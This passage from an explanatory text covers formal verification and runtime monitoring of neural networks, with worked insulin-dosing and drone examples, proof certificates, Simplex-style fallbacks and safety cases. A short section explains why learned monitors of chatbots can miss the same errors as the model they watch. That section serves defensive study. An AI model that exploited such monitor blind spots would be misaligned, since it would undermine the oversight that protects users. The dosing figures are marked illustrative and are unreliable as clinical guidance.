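In 2026 the organisers stopped tolerating small errors in a counterexample's input, and the dosing model shows why. The model gives no insulin at a glucose of 3.9 or below. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could claim to disprove that rule, which is true, by submitting a patient at 3.9001, who receives a thousandth of a unit. The organisers also run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict repeatable, but that it still depends on how that environment rounds.

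The benchmark of small vision transformers has no such protection against false proofs, because its proposers removed most of the known counterexamples. ACT's 200 proofs there are therefore hard to judge. No other tool proved more than 123, and ACT proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 image networks, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers do not call ACT's transformer results wrong, but nobody can confirm them without better evidence.

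### Proofs that another program can check

The best remedy for errors in a verifier is to have it write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added this ability to the neural network verifier Marabou in 2022.

The proof that the dosing model never gives more than 5 units is a list of four cases, one for each combination of the nodes' modes. A checker confirms that the list is complete and repeats the arithmetic in each case. The case where the first node is off and the second is on is impossible because it would require both s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 1. The checking is simple arithmetic that a short program can do with exact fractions, even though finding good cases and slopes takes a sophisticated search.

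The proof may contain millions of cases, and it still covers only the network in exact arithmetic, so the developer must account for rounding separately. But a bug in the verifier could no longer produce a false certificate unless the checker was faulty too. In the vancomycin study, the proof assistant Rocq could check Marabou's result instead of taking it as an axiom. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

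Until then, an assessor can run two verifiers built by different teams and test both on some properties known to be false. For example, the dosing model is known to give more than 3.9 units for some inputs, so a verifier that "proves" it never does has a fault.

### What a change invalidates

| Change | What is no longer supported | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including after retraining | Proofs and statistical certificates for the old network | Run the verifier and the tests again |
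| New chip, library or number format | The allowance for rounding | Recalculate the allowance |
| New sensor | The assumed measurement error | Measure the error and, if it is larger, prove a stricter property |
| New patient group | Assumptions about the body, and statistical certificates | Check the assumptions and draw a new sample |
| New clinical limit | The property itself | Rewrite the property and run the verifier again |

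A retrained network may fail a property that the old one satisfied. For a small dosing network, verifying it again may take only seconds or minutes, so there is little reason to skip it. For larger networks, a developer can save time by reusing the way the old proof divided the problem into cases. Shubham Ugare and colleagues found in 2023 that this made verification two to four times faster on average. A limit on the difference between the old and new networks can also preserve a proof, as with quantisation.

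A new patient group is harder to handle because the old proof remains true and can look relevant. The vancomycin proof covers patients who weigh 50 to 100 kg. A child of 20 kg is outside that range, which a simple input check would catch. An adult with failing kidneys may be inside every range, but their body removes the drug more slowly than the proof assumes. If the elimination constant in the worked example is 0.01 per hour instead of 0.1, the "safe" dose of 517 mg raises the concentration to about 21.4 mg/L, above the limit of 20. No input check would catch this, because the network has no input for kidney function.

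### A monitor with a fallback

Many networks are too large to verify. An engineer can instead prove the safety of a small component that limits what such a network can do.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple fallback controller, and a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in charge. The design depends on a set R of safe states from which the fallback can keep the system in R indefinitely. At each step, the monitor allows the complex controller's action u in state x only if

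every state that could follow from x and u is in R.

Otherwise the fallback takes over. A system that starts in R stays there, whatever the complex controller does. The developer has to prove that the fallback works from every state in R and that the monitor predicts the next states correctly, but needs no proof about the network.

For a drone that must not cross a boundary, R depends on the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and 40 metres while braking. The monitor therefore has to command braking at least 50 metres from the boundary. At 10 metres per second, 15 metres is enough.

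ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017 for drones, describes this kind of design for aircraft under the name run-time assurance. The developer can apply the strictest software rules to the monitor and the fallback, which are ordinary code that engineers can trace and test. This could allow a critical system to use a learned function without a proof about that function, as long as the monitor and fallback can prevent a catastrophe.

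The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has had a similar safeguard since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. A computer continually calculates whether the aircraft can still pull up before hitting the ground, and takes over at the last moment if the pilot does not react. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

### A dose limiter

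The same idea can protect a patient from the dosing model. The numbers here are illustrative and are not a guide to treatment. Let g be the glucose reading, e the largest sensor error, a the active insulin, and k the most that one unit of insulin can lower the patient's glucose. To keep glucose from falling below 4, the limiter delivers

max(0, the smaller of the model's dose and (g − e − 4)/k − a).

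With e = 1 and k = 1, it works as follows.

| Glucose reading | Active insulin | Model's dose | Limit | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the counterexample found at the start, which the limiter prevents without retraining. When the reading is 8 or more, the limiter never changes this model's dose.

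The limiter is safe because it keeps the projected glucose level, which is the true glucose minus k × a, at or above 4. This is the level to which glucose would fall if all the active insulin took effect and nothing raised it. Whenever the limiter delivers a dose, k times the total active insulin is at most g − e − 4. The true glucose is at least g − e, so the projected level after the dose is at least 4. Between doses, each unit that takes effect lowers glucose by at most k and reduces the active insulin by 1, so the projected level cannot fall. A patient whose projected level starts at 4 or above therefore stays at or above 4, however many doses follow.

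The argument does not depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining and would apply equally to a model with a billion parameters. As one extra precaution, the program must deliver nothing if the network's output is not a valid number.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions about the patient and the equipment. If one unit can lower a patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L instead of 1, the 4 units in the table's first row could lower it from 10 to 2. Setting k to 2 would reduce that dose to 2.5 units. Exercise can lower glucose without any insulin, and current sensors are often wrong by more than 1 mmol/L, so a real limiter would need larger allowances. Each allowance would leave some patients with high glucose for longer.

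The limiter and the network also rely on the same sensor, so the pump needs a fallback if the sensor stops working. A low preset rate with an alarm is a better fallback than stopping insulin. Stopping is safe for a short time, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis.

### Shields and learned safety boundaries

Researchers call a component like the limiter a shield because it corrects dangerous actions and otherwise leaves the network in control. The dose limiter gives a guarantee because it relies on explicit, testable assumptions, whereas the insulin shield described earlier relied on a learned model's predictions and so gave no certificate.

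It may be impossible to write down the set R by hand for a robot or an aircraft, but researchers can train a second, smaller network B to describe it, with B(x) ≥ 0 meaning that state x is in R. A verifier then has to prove that every state in R is safe and that the controller always keeps the system in R. During operation, the monitor calculates B for the predicted next state and switches to the proved controller if the result is negative.

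The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, for control tasks with two to six measurements. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted the other six. Some failures were likely because the proposers supplied networks from both before and after a final stage of training. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but each property covers every state within the task's limits, not just a small region around one example.

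A monitor can also run a verifier while the system is in use. For example, a hospital could send a scan to a radiologist whenever the verifier fails to prove local robustness.

### Why conversation is different

Dosing and flight suit this approach because engineers can measure how close the system is to danger, using values such as glucose, altitude and distance. Physiology or physics also limits how fast these values can change. For a conversation, no formula measures how close a reply is to a harmful one or predicts what a user will do after reading it.

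A chatbot's monitor is therefore usually another learned model, which also makes errors. Suppose a chatbot gives one unsafe reply in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5 per cent of unsafe replies. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to how the chatbot fails, one in 20,000 of the chatbot's replies will be unsafe and reach a user. But the monitor may tend to miss the same subtle mistakes that the chatbot makes, especially if both learned from similar text.

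There is also no reliably safe fallback. Refusing to answer is harmless if the user wanted a recipe, but could delay treatment for someone describing a heart attack. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study of medical advice were omissions, which blocking a reply cannot fix.

Monitoring works better for narrow parts of a conversation. For example, ordinary software can check any drug dose in a reply against a table of maximum doses, but it first has to recognise the drug, the amount and the patient's age correctly.

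### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. It starts with a claim about the whole product and divides that claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions. For the insulin pump, a proof supports the claim that the limiter keeps glucose at or above 4 if the proof's assumptions hold. Measurements support those assumptions, and a clinical trial supports the claim that the doses control glucose well.

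Combining evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that fewer than one dose in a million is based on an undetected excessive sensor error. Testing this directly would take 3 million doses without a failure. Instead, the manufacturer could compare 30,000 sensor readings with blood tests and find no error above the allowance, which supports a rate below one in 10,000. It could then deliberately create 300 such errors and show that a second sensor detects them all, which supports a miss rate below one in 100. Together, these roughly 30,000 tests support the one-in-a-million target with at least 90 per cent confidence.

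This calculation is reliable only if the trials are independent and the 300 artificial errors resemble real ones. Thousands of readings from one sensor are not independent trials. The safety case should also consider errors in the proof, the limiter's code and the estimate of k, which these tests do not measure.

A safety case can fail if nobody challenges it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. An assessor should therefore look for evidence against each claim and check that a test or monitor covers every assumption in a proof.

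Monitoring can show when those assumptions stop being true. The pump can record every dose that the limiter reduces. If the limiter reduced 2 per cent of doses during the trial but reduces 10 per cent at a new hospital, the patients or sensors there may differ from those in the trial, and the manufacturer can investigate before anyone is harmed.
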